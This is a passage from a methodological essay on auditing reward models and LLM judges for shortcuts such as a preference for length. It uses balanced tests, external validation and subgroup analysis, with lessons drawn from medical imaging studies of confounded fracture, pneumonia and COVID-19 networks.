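The researchers also planted a shortcut to check that their method could detect one. They built a training set in which most images of each view came from a single scanner (e.g. 700 of 1,000 femur images), and a control set with 300 images of every view from every scanner. The similarity rose for networks trained on the first set and stayed at the level of unrelated tasks for those trained on the control set. Any auditor who reports that an evaluator is free of shortcuts should be able to show a similar positive control.

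But the comparison covers only the last layer, and a scanner could still influence the features that the last layer treats as anatomy. The comparison also requires the model's weights. An auditor of a commercial LLM judge has only the scores, and so has to change the test set to find out whether the judge uses a suspected shortcut.

### Balancing the variables in hip X-rays

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) changed the test set for a network that detects fractures. The study used 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, and about 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. The researchers took five facts about the patient from the records (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 about the hospital's process, including the scanner, the department, the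 technician and whether the order had priority.

All 19 of these variables were predictable from the X-rays to some degree, with an AUC of 1.00 for scanner model, 0.98 for scanner brand and 0.79 for order priority. Most were also associated with fracture, which made them confounders.

The AUC for predicting fracture was 0.78 from the image alone. Adding the patient data raised it to 0.86, and then adding the hospital-process data raised it to 0.91. The process data alone gave an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

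To find out what the image-only network was using, the researchers kept all 207 fracture images in the test set and varied which non-fracture images they included. They first chose these at random. Then, for each fracture, they chose the most similar patient without one, and repeated this using more variables to measure similarity.

| Images without a fracture | AUC of the image-only network |
|---|---|
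| All of them | 0.78 |
| Random selection | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital-process variables | 0.52 |

The last value has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the network did no better than guessing. An earlier version of the paper, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018), also reports how many images the network flagged at a cutoff. The random and fully matched sets contained the same 207 fracture images, and the network flagged 155 of them in the first set and 153 in the second. But its false alarms rose from 49 of 209 healthy hips in the random set to 128 of 204 in the fully matched set, where the healthy hips came from the same kinds of patients, scanners and departments as the broken ones.

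This was not a strong fracture detector to begin with. It used images shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, summarised each one in ten numbers, and was trained on only 572 fractures. The labels came from software that read the radiologists' notes. Matching does not by itself ruin a model's score. When Badgeley and colleagues matched the test images of a better network from Adelaide, which first zoomed in on the hip joint, its AUC stayed at 0.99. However, that network was trained on more fractures, and its test was easier because the Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match on.

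Old people break their hips more often, so there may be nothing wrong with a system using age if it works alone. But a doctor who already knows the patient's age and treats the network's output as fresh evidence counts age twice. In a simulation of this, combining the network's output with the patient data as if the two were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. Double counting can also happen with evaluators, for example if a benchmark adds marks for thoroughness to the score of a judge that already favors long answers.

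Process data alone gave 0.89, which suggests an easy first check for evaluators. The auditor can fit a simple model that predicts the expert grade only from word count, number of headings and similar features. If this model predicts the grade about as well as the evaluator does, the evaluator's agreement with the experts is poor evidence that it responds to content.

### Balancing a set of answer pairs

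Suppose experts have marked the better answer in each of 1,000 pairs. The better answer is the longer one in 700 pairs and the shorter one in 300. An evaluator picks the better answer in 665 of the 700 and in 135 of the 300. It is right in 800 pairs, or 80% overall, but its accuracy is 95% when the better answer is longer and only 45% when it is shorter.

A balanced test gives the two groups equal weight. The auditor can discard 400 of the 700 pairs at random, as Badgeley and colleagues discarded surplus X-rays, or keep them all and average the two percentages. Averaging is better here because it uses every expert grade. The balanced accuracy is (95 + 45)/2, or 70%. The table adds two imaginary evaluators for comparison.

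| Evaluator | Better answer longer (700) | Better answer shorter (300) | Overall | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one in the example | 95% | 45% | 80% | 70% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 0% | 70% | 50% |
| Ignores length | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The first and third evaluators have the same overall accuracy, so comparing accuracy would not distinguish them, however much data of the same kind were added.

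The example also gives a rough estimate of how much length affects the evaluator's choices. The odds of a correct choice are 665 to 35, or 19 to 1, in the first group, and 135 to 165, or 0.82 to 1, in the second. Suppose that length multiplies the odds by some factor when it favors the correct choice and divides them by the same factor when it favors the wrong one. The odds from the difference in quality alone are then the square root of 19 × 0.82, or about 3.9 to 1, and the factor for length is about 4.8. By this estimate, length influences the evaluator slightly more than the difference in quality does.

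That calculation assumes that the pairs in both groups are equally hard, which they may not be. Experts may prefer the shorter answer mainly when the two are close in quality. The auditor can check whether physicians also disagree more about the 300 pairs than about the 700.

Sample size also matters. With 300 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around 45% runs from about 39% to 51%. The evaluator is clearly worse when length misleads, but the interval includes 50%, so it may be no worse than a coin flip. If the better answer were shorter in only 50 of the 1,000 pairs, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points. The auditor should therefore deliberately collect enough misleading pairs.

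Sorting into groups stops working when the list of suspected shortcuts grows. Ten yes-or-no shortcuts produce 1,024 combinations, more than there are pairs. It is then easier to match answers, using the distance that Badgeley and colleagues used to match patients. This distance scales the difference on each variable to between 0 and 1, then averages across the variables. Suppose one answer has 300 words and another has 400, in a collection where lengths differ by up to 1,000 words. Both have headings, but only one names a source. The distance between them is (0.1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.37. For each good answer, the auditor picks the closest bad one and checks which the evaluator scores higher. If the evaluator is a reward model, both should answer the same question, so the auditor needs several answers to each question. Finally, the auditor should confirm that the suspected shortcuts no longer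 predict the grade in the matched set.

### Style-controlled pairs in RM-Bench

RM-Bench is a public test for reward models that builds in this kind of balance. It covers chat, math, code and safety, and provides each correct and incorrect answer in several styles, from short and plain to detailed and formatted. The correct answer is more elaborate in Easy pairs, the styles match in Normal pairs, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in Hard pairs. Because the same answers appear at every level, a gap in accuracy between Easy and Hard can't come from harder questions, which is an advantage over sorting existing pairs.

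*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports from earlier work with the benchmark that many reward models choose almost at random on the Hard pairs. These models can often tell a correct answer from an incorrect one, but presenting the incorrect answer more elaborately is enough to offset their preference for the correct one.

Sun and colleagues also give evidence that such models use their internal formatting features and don't merely contain them. They compared 500 answers with and without formatting marks to find internal features that responded to the marks. Then they set the ten strongest to zero in six reward models built on Llama 3.1. Accuracy on the Hard pairs rose by 7.3 percentage points on average, while overall performance held steady. If the models had ignored these features, removing them should have changed little.

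The inference is somewhat weaker because the method replaces part of the model's internal state with an approximate reconstruction. In the layers studied, reconstruction alone shifted scores by roughly 0.65 to 1.14 points. An equal shift for both answers cancels out, but an uneven one could change which answer is chosen when their scores are close. Anyone repeating the experiment should also zero ten unrelated features and compare the results.

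RM-Bench has no medical subset, so a good Hard score is only indirect evidence about an evaluator of clinical answers. The design is easy to copy with medical questions, provided a clinician checks that each restyled answer still contains the same advice.

### What a balanced test can miss

Balanced tests transfer well to AI evaluators because they need only answers, grades and scores, so they work on a commercial LLM judge as well as on a reward model with public weights. Word counts and headings are also easier to measure than most of what Badgeley and colleagues had to extract from hospital records.

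In the example's 300 pairs, experts judged the shorter answer to be better, so an evaluator that chooses the longer one is mistaken unless the experts were wrong. Length may often be a fair sign of quality elsewhere, since a complete answer takes more words, but that is more of a problem for tests that simply penalise a preference for length.

The serious limitation of this approach is that it tests only the shortcuts on the list. Automatic search can add only features that a line of code can express. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method can't detect topic or style biases. In the RewardBench 2 subset on following precise instructions, it tested 95 patterns and found none that predicted the label. That could mean that the subset has no surface cues, or that it has cues the search can't express. Sorting answers by source alone, as imaging researchers sort scans by hospital, needs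 no list of features but doesn't reveal which feature is responsible. Groups of cases that nobody thought to name require a different kind of test.

Even a careful list of suspected shortcuts can be incomplete. Badgeley and colleagues left out hundreds of technical fields in the image files because most seemed trivial or duplicated other variables. Matching on age and sex, the variables a researcher would probably think of first, lowered the AUC of their network only from 0.77 to 0.76, so an auditor who matched on nothing else would have passed a network that could not detect a fracture.

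## Testing on outside data

Unlike a balanced test, a test on outside data needs no list of suspected shortcuts. In external validation, imaging researchers test a trained network on cases from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. They compare its AUC there with its AUC in an internal test on held-out cases from the training hospitals. If the network relied on something peculiar to the training hospitals, its AUC should be lower at the outside hospital, even if nobody has identified what it relied on.

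### A pneumonia network in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, made this comparison with 158,323 chest X-rays. They combined ChestX-ray14, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection, with 42,396 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network of providers in Indiana. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained one network on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both, and used the Indiana X-rays only for testing. The table shows the AUCs.

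| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The jointly trained network had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from its two training hospitals. But its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone, about the same as each single-hospital network scored on X-rays from its own hospital. Training on both hospitals had barely changed the network's ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones at the same hospital. The pooled AUC was higher because it also compared patients from different hospitals.

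A program can score well on the combined X-rays by using only the hospital each came from, because pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai collection than in the NIH one. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia, and the NIH supplied 80% of those without. Suppose a program ignores the images and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. If we pick a case and a non-case at random, 73% of the time the case comes from Mount Sinai and the non-case from the NIH, so the program ranks them correctly. Another 25% of the time both come from the same hospital, and the tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this ranking on their test set, which is higher than any of their networks achieved within a single hospital.

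As with the knee X-rays, a network can easily identify where an image came from. The researchers trained one to do this, and it identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. The metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture helped, but cropping it out would not have solved the problem, because most regions of the image were enough on their own. Another network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its inpatient wards without a mistake. The department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

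In Indiana, the jointly trained network's AUC was 0.815 (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885). The interval is wide because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, but the drop from the network's internal score of 0.931 is still statistically significant. The jointly trained network had both the largest drop and the highest score in Indiana, though 39 cases are too few to be sure of the ranking. An auditor who chose the network with the smallest drop would have picked the one trained on NIH data, which scored lowest in Indiana. The outside score matters more than the drop, because an inflated internal score makes the drop look larger.

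Calculating the AUC within each hospital was enough to show much of this without the Indiana data. An auditor with answers from several models can likewise measure the evaluator's agreement with the experts separately for each model. If agreement is much higher when the answers are pooled, the evaluator may be recognising the models. A good evaluator could also produce this gap, because it would find it easy to rank a strong model's answers above a weak one's.

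### Changing only the prevalence

To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
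| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network performed almost identically on internal and outside data. As the rates moved apart in either direction, the internal AUC rose, although pneumonia had not become any easier to see. In the most extreme dataset, sorting by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76.

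The internal part of this result is well supported, but the outside part is weaker because the Indiana figures all depend on the same 39 cases. The intervals for the balanced network (0.645 to 0.819) and the most extreme one (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. The significance tests compare each network's internal score with its own outside score, so they don't directly establish that the imbalance made the network worse in Indiana.

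Anyone who trains a reward model can copy this experiment. It takes two training sets of equal size, one in which both sources supply good answers equally often and one in which most good answers come from a single source.

### COVID-19 networks and separate sources

Both of Zech and colleagues' training hospitals had patients with and without pneumonia. Early COVID-19 researchers, however, often took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another, so every difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Researchers at the University of Washington's Allen School call this worst-case confounding. A within-source AUC can't reveal it, because each source contains only positive or only negative X-rays.

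Allen School researchers reproduced the problem. According to the school's account, their networks performed well on internal images but lost half their accuracy on a second dataset, which stood in for new hospitals. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) give the technical details in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific publications, with the older NIH collection. The AUC fell from 0.992 on internal images to 0.76 on outside images. "Half" refers to the margin above guessing (an AUC of 0.5), which shrank from 0.49 to 0.26.

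The second dataset came from a single region of Spain, and the researchers expected it to be safer. A network trained on it did even worse when tested on the first dataset, falling from 0.995 to 0.70. One of the second dataset's two collections came from a single hospital and the other from several, over a different period, and these differences were apparently enough to cause the drop.

DeGrave and colleagues also checked less damning explanations for the gap. Simpler networks showed the same gap, so network size did not cause it. X-rays chosen for publication probably show more obvious disease than those of everyone with a positive test, so the researchers tried counting only outside patients in whose X-rays a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. The team also built and audited hundreds of variants, as reported in Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect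 COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, so the gap was not an accident of one training run.

An evaluator's data can have the same fault. If physicians wrote all the good answers in a training set and a language model wrote all the bad ones, a reward model can score perfectly on internal test data by recognising machine-written prose. Testing the reward model requires both good and bad answers from physicians and from language models.

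### How much radiology models usually lose

Those two studies tested for problems in data likely to contain them. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) is a broader review of 86 algorithms with both internal and external results. Performance was worse on external data for 81% of the algorithms. It fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 49% of them, and by at least 0.10 for 24%. None of the study characteristics that the reviewers examined was associated with the size of the drop, so an auditor can't predict it from a description of the model.

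Some algorithms did better on outside data, but Yu and colleagues warn that such results may come from leaked data or unrepresentative test sets. Pearson, in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, quotes one example, a public set of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward cases.

Newer reviews are smaller. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) found only six eligible CT and MRI studies, with a median AUC loss of about 0.03. One of the six tested a neck fracture detector on older trauma patients. The detector still found 86% of the fractures, but false alarms rose from 6% to 30% of the patients without a fracture. An evaluator with a pass mark could likewise rank answers reasonably well but pass far too many or too few. The auditor should therefore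 compare pass rates as well as rankings.

*Deep learning for detecting early gastric cancer with white-light endoscopy* reports that networks for detecting early stomach cancer had an AUC of 0.97 on internal data and 0.89 on external data. The external figure combines only four studies and shows signs of publication bias, so the true drop may be larger.

### Causes of a drop, and shortcuts that cause none

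Even a network that used no shortcuts could have scored differently on the Indiana and Mount Sinai X-rays, so a drop in performance is not enough to establish its cause. The Indiana X-rays all came from outpatients, whereas most of the Mount Sinai ones came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The Mount Sinai labels also counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

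Some shortcuts cause no loss of accuracy on outside data, because hospitals everywhere use portable scanners for their sickest patients and treat collapsed lungs with chest drains. Zech and colleagues point out that networks exploiting such practices "may even generalize well" and still have little clinical use. A network that detects chest drains could pass external validation in a dozen hospitals and still miss untreated patients in all of them.

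DeGrave and colleagues found evidence of this in their own data. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex, or the direction from which the X-ray was taken, had AUCs of about 0.95 or higher even on outside images. If men test positive more often than women in both the training data and the outside data, a COVID-19 network can use sex as a shortcut in both. Shortcuts may therefore also account for some of the network's AUC of 0.76 on outside images.

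The evaluator from the earlier balancing example shows both problems. It picked the better answer in 95% of pairs when that answer was longer and in 45% when it was shorter. Suppose those two rates stay fixed and the auditor tests the evaluator on sources that differ only in how often the better answer is longer.

| Better answer is longer in | Evaluator that favors length | Evaluator that ignores length |
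|---|---|---|
| 70% of pairs (as inside) | 80% | 80% |
| 50% of pairs | 70% | 80% |
| 90% of pairs | 90% | 80% |

The preference for length is invisible at a source with the original mix and looks like an improvement at the 90% source. Even a 10-point drop doesn't distinguish this evaluator from the one that ignores length, which would also fall to 70% if the outside pairs were harder. Splitting the outside pairs by length distinguishes them, because the gap between 95% and 45% appears at every source.

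### What "outside" means for an evaluator

A reward model has a training set, so data from any other source counts as outside data. Outside data is harder to identify for an LLM judge. If its developers revised the prompt until the judge agreed with experts on a set of cases, those cases are internal. A published benchmark may also be in the judge's training text. New, unpublished cases are safer to test on.

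Hospitals differ in many ways at once, so an imaging researcher who tests a model on another hospital's data has to test all those differences together. An auditor of text has more control, because they can change one feature and keep the rest the same.

| Change | Hold still | What a drop may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Experts or institution | Questions and answers | The evaluator has learned one group's tastes |
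| Model that wrote the answers | Questions and experts | It relies on a familiar style |
| Questions or specialty | Answering models | It lacks knowledge of the new subject |
| Language or health system | Clinical problem | It follows literal wording or foreign rules |
| Date | Everything | The supplier has changed the model |

Researchers have made few of these changes in medicine. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) examined 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*. Two of the studies tested a judge across specialties, and none tested whether its scores were stable over time. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the rest had a median of three. In their proposed framework, Li and colleagues recommend a panel at one site if the scores affect only research, specialists from several sites if people check the output before clinical use, and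 replication at several institutions if the scores directly influence care. These requirements are sensible, but almost no current evaluator meets them.

### New answers and new questions

The best-controlled evidence comes from mathematics, where answers are objectively right or wrong. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained LLM judges to choose between a right and a wrong solution. Both solutions in a pair came from the same model, so a judge could not find the right one by recognising which model wrote it. One set of pairs came from four older or weaker models and another from five newer or stronger ones.

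Every judge trained on the weaker models' solutions did worse on the stronger models' solutions. Unfamiliarity must account for part of this drop, because judges trained on the stronger models' solutions did better on the same test pairs, by up to 7.6 percentage points. If the drop came only from stronger models' mistakes being harder to spot, these judges should also have done worse on the stronger models' solutions than on the weaker models', but they generally did better. They still graded the weaker models' solutions about as well as judges trained on those solutions did, so retraining lost little accuracy on the weaker models' solutions.

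Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions that were not in their training data, even though the same models wrote the solutions. An evaluator tested on new answers to old questions may therefore look better than it is. The judges were fairly small, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in a large commercial judge.

An evaluator of AI agents lost far more performance when the tasks changed than when the agent's model changed. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trains a reward model on records of agents' attempts at tasks, to separate successes from failures. The AUC was about 0.86 for agent models seen in training. For an unseen model, it was 0.795 after training on one model's attempts and 0.835 after training on two. On unseen benchmarks, the AUC fell to or below that of an untrained encoder, and training on more benchmarks did not help. Training on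 more varied answers seems to make an evaluator more robust, but this result gives no reason to expect that a grader trained in cardiology and neurology will work in dermatology.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.3% when the prompts were translated, and to 65.7% when random words replaced some words in the answers. The random-word result is less useful to an auditor, because no real source produces text like that.

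A policy in training also keeps producing answers that are unfamiliar to the evaluator. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a medical policy's training reward rose to 72% while its score on an outside benchmark peaked at 31.2% and then fell.

### New specialties, languages and health systems

How closely LLM judges agree with experts depends heavily on the task. In the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, agreement ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured clinical documents and from 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. The studies used different measures, so these ranges are only roughly comparable. The experts also agreed less with one another about complex reasoning. In one study, agreement between a panel of LLM judges and clinicians was 0.47, while agreement among the clinicians themselves was only 0.43. A high score on discharge summaries is therefore no evidence that a judge can assess a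 diagnosis. If a judge scores poorly on diagnoses, the cause may be an unreliable reference standard.

Language is harder to test because a translation changes the question too. *HealMed*, a set of medical questions in nine languages, has a machine-translated version and a version corrected by two medical experts per language. Five models answered both, and an LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 against a reference answer. *HealMed* (2026) reports that scores were lower on the corrected version in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset. It suggests this is because the judge follows the literal wording of machine translation more closely.

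That is plausible, but the answering models also saw different wording, and they may have written better answers to the literal version. Having experts grade a sample of both sets of answers would show which explanation is right. The effect was also small, averaging between 0.06 and 0.12 points depending on the language. An auditor should worry more about the lower scores in less common languages. Scores were 1.26 points lower in Zulu than in English, and only a Zulu-speaking physician can judge how much of that gap reflects a real difference in the answers.

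Using a rubric in another country did more harm. Hisada and colleagues reworded some criteria for Japan, and 17.7% of verdicts on those criteria differed between the translated and adapted rubrics. Repeating the same grading changes 7.3% of verdicts, so roughly one in ten changed because of the difference in rubrics. Adaptation also reduced false penalties on the adapted negative criteria by 7.1 percentage points.

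Swapping in local names is not enough. One penalty concerned the ingredients of a cough syrup, which are different in the Japanese product. If only the drug's name had been replaced, an answer that described the Japanese product correctly would have lost points.

These changes barely affected the models' rankings, and 139 of the 153 pairs of models kept the same order (Kendall's tau = 0.817). An auditor who moves an evaluator to a new health system has to check individual verdicts, and local physicians have to read the rubric first.

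### New experts

The simplest outside test would be to have physicians at another institution rate the same answers and see whether the evaluator still agrees. Because the answers are the same, any change in agreement could come only from the physicians. Direct evidence is scarce. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study at several centers in which ratings from more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators, and another in which the best of five LLM judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Both studies give reason not to trust a single overall figure, but neither shows how much an evaluator's agreement drops when it is tested against experts who did not take part in its validation.

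A second AI evaluator can't replace the new experts. Gehrmann prompted several LLM judges to decide whether summaries in various languages were faithful to their source articles. Two of the strongest judges agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, while human raters had agreed on 73%. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that the two judges rely on similar features. Both also correlated less well with the human ratings than a model trained on ratings from the same collection, although that training gave the model an advantage.

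### Choosing the outside source

External validation is worth doing for evaluators, but it will probably catch less than it did in imaging. A hospital's metal marker is a local feature, so a network that depends on it fails elsewhere. An evaluator may also depend on local features, such as one model's phrasing, one country's emergency number or one hospital's protocol, and outside tests can expose this. But all answers have length and fluency, wherever they come from. If these correlate with good grades as strongly at the new institution as at the old one, an evaluator that relies on them will pass.

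Auditors should therefore choose outside sources where the suspected shortcut is likely to fail, rather than those that are easiest to obtain. If the evaluator may be rewarding length, three more teaching hospitals that like thorough answers would add little. A service whose clinicians want a one-line dose would be a better test, as would a model that writes long, confident nonsense. The test should also include answers from the newest models, since the evaluator will have to grade them.

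The outside set also has to be large enough for an auditor to detect a drop in agreement. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 75% requires about 1,100 pairs in each of the two sets. For a drop from 80% to 70%, about 290 in each are enough. With 50 outside cases, finding no significant drop is very weak evidence that agreement held up.

Before paying for all those grades, it makes sense to have the new experts grade a small pilot and count how often they prefer the longer answer. If they do so about as often as the experts in the original data, the full comparison can't reveal whether the evaluator favors length, and the money is better spent on pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

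## Testing subgroups separately

Suppose an evaluator agrees with experts on 95% of ordinary answers but on only 60% of answers that give a drug dose. If a fifth of the answers give a dose, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%, or 88%, which many auditors would accept. If only one answer in twenty gives a dose, the same evaluator scores 93%. A test at another hospital with the same mix of answers would not reveal the problem either.

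A subgroup test measures performance separately for each kind of case. The auditor only has to decide which cases to separate, and does not have to guess what the model relies on, which is necessary when balancing a suspected confounder.

### Pneumothorax with and without a drain

The network that missed untreated collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax, close to the published result it was meant to reproduce. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, so they had a radiologist mark which pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain.

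| Pneumothorax cases | Share of cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.87 |
| With a drain | 80% | 0.94 |
| Without a drain | 20% | 0.77 |

The network did worst on the untreated fifth of patients, who are the ones in danger. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call it hidden stratification when a label such as "pneumothorax" covers distinct kinds of case that nobody has separated.

Faulty labels may explain part of the gap, since about 40% of the cases without a drain were mislabeled, compared with 10% of those with one. If the mislabeled X-rays stayed in the test and the network scored them like other X-rays without pneumothorax, its AUC on them would be 0.5. Its AUC on the real cases without a drain would then be (0.77 − 0.4 × 0.5)/0.6, or 0.95. The same correction raises the AUC for drained cases to 0.99, so the gap shrinks from 0.17 to 0.04. This estimate is rough because the 40% figure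 is uncertain.

There is better evidence that such networks use the drain. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) trained their own networks on two X-ray collections and found higher predicted probabilities of pneumothorax when a drain was present, in patients with and without the disease. They also used a different set of drain labels, which marked a drain in only 43% of the women and 50% of the men with pneumothorax in the NIH collection. The shortcut is therefore well established, but its size and the share of treated patients are not. An auditor should check the quality of the labels within each subgroup before comparing scores.

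### Three ways to find subgroups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three procedures. In the first, an expert lists the subgroups in advance and labels the test cases accordingly. They tested the Adelaide hip fracture network this way. It found 98.1% of all 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. These percentages imply that the network missed about 12 fractures, about four of them subtle, so subtle fractures made up 6% of the fractures but about a third of the misses.

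That result isn't evidence of a shortcut, because subtle fractures are harder for people to see too. A model can also do badly on a subgroup because it is rare in the training data or has unreliable labels, so an auditor can use a low score to decide where to look but not to identify the cause.

The researchers also labeled subgroups in MURA, a public collection of bone and joint X-rays marked only as normal or abnormal. The model's AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for X-rays showing metal hardware and 0.76 for those showing degenerative joint disease. This gap is larger than the one for chest drains, but the researchers considered it unlikely to matter clinically because joint degeneration is rarely urgent or unexpected. Auditors need to weigh subgroup results by the harm an error would cause.

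Labelling in advance covers only the subgroups that the expert thinks of. The second procedure, reading the model's errors, is not limited to those, and it is how the radiologist noticed the missing drains. It takes less work, but someone has to recognise the pattern, and a rare and dangerous kind of case may produce too few errors to show one.

The third procedure uses a program to propose the subgroups. For each test image with a given label, the researchers took the numbers that the network computes just before its final output. K-means, a standard clustering method, then grouped images with similar numbers into two to five clusters. Among clusters of more than 100 images, the program picked pairs with very different error rates for a person to inspect.

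Clustering can only separate kinds of case that the network's features separate. It worked for chest drains, which appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one. It failed on the MURA dataset, where hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%. A person comparing those clusters would probably have noticed neither.

### Later automatic methods

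Olesen and colleagues refined the clustering by adding a small layer to the network to compress its features and by ranking clusters on their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct label (0 or 1). Unlike accuracy, it needs no cutoff.

Their method led them back to the chest drain, which helped to explain why pneumothorax networks had performed differently on men and women even after training on equal numbers of each. Earlier researchers had suspected anatomy. When Olesen and colleagues gave both sexes the same share of drains in the test set, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A gap between two groups can therefore come from a shortcut that is more common in one of them.

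The researchers also applied the method to atelectasis and noticed that the best and worst clusters seemed to differ in how many X-rays showed ECG cables. To check, they labeled 100 X-rays from each of four clusters. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the worst cluster and 10% of the best. Among patients with it, they appeared in 50% of the worst and 99% of the best. One would expect this pattern if the network treated cables as a sign of disease, but the researchers did not confirm that explanation with a balanced test. Identifying this possible confounder took only 400 labels, and the labelers were not radiologists.

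Clustering a model's own features can miss errors if training has led the model to discard the details that cause them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) therefore clusters the images instead. It uses a Fourier transform to measure how much of each X-ray's signal lies in coarse structure and how much in fine detail, then groups X-rays with similarly shaped profiles.

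For fluid around the lung in the NIH collection, splitting by age, sex or viewing direction gave AUCs between 0.824 and 0.863, while the worst group found by the spectral method had an AUC of 0.645. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the worst of many small groups will have a low AUC partly by chance. However, Halimi and colleagues ran a control for a simpler version of their clustering, and AUCs varied more between its clusters than between random groups of the same sizes. X-rays with unusual profiles had lower AUCs than the full test set in seven of nine combinations of disease and hospital but higher ones in the other two, so an unusual image is a reason to test the model but not a reliable sign of failure.

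### Models that miss a whole diagnosis

Testing even the simplest subgroups, the individual diagnoses, can reveal a severe failure. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five open models 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The questions covered seven findings, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases for each, spread evenly across sexes and age groups.

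Two of the models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, detected none of the 432 pneumothoraces. They often described the signs of a collapsed lung fluently but then reported that the image showed none. On the same images, MedGemma detected 38% and Lingshu 67%. Because the labels came from radiology reports, Kale and Bajwa repeated the test on a second collection in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. The first two models again detected none of 432, including the 144 largest.

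Overall accuracy did give some warning about these two models, which scored 53% and 52% on a test where guessing would score 50%. MedGemma's result is more worrying because it had the best overall accuracy, 70%, and still missed most of the pneumothoraces. It detected 95% of atelectasis cases, but it also reported atelectasis in 68% of the X-rays without it. Testing it only on positive cases would have hidden those false alarms.

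### Subgroups for an evaluator

An audit of an evaluator needs subgroups based on what could be wrong with the work. Specialty and question length are easier to record, but an evaluator can do equally well in cardiology and dermatology while missing dose errors in both. Each group of faulty answers also needs sound answers for comparison, since an evaluator that rejects everything will catch every error.

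| What is wrong | Example | Sound answers to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Dose error | Ten times the correct dose | The same drug at the correct dose |
| Missed contraindication | Isotretinoin for a pregnant patient | Isotretinoin after ruling out pregnancy |
| Invalid statistics | Counting ten scans of one patient as ten patients | The same data analysed by patient |
| Unsupported conclusion | A trial in severe cases cited as proof for everyone | A claim limited to severe cases |

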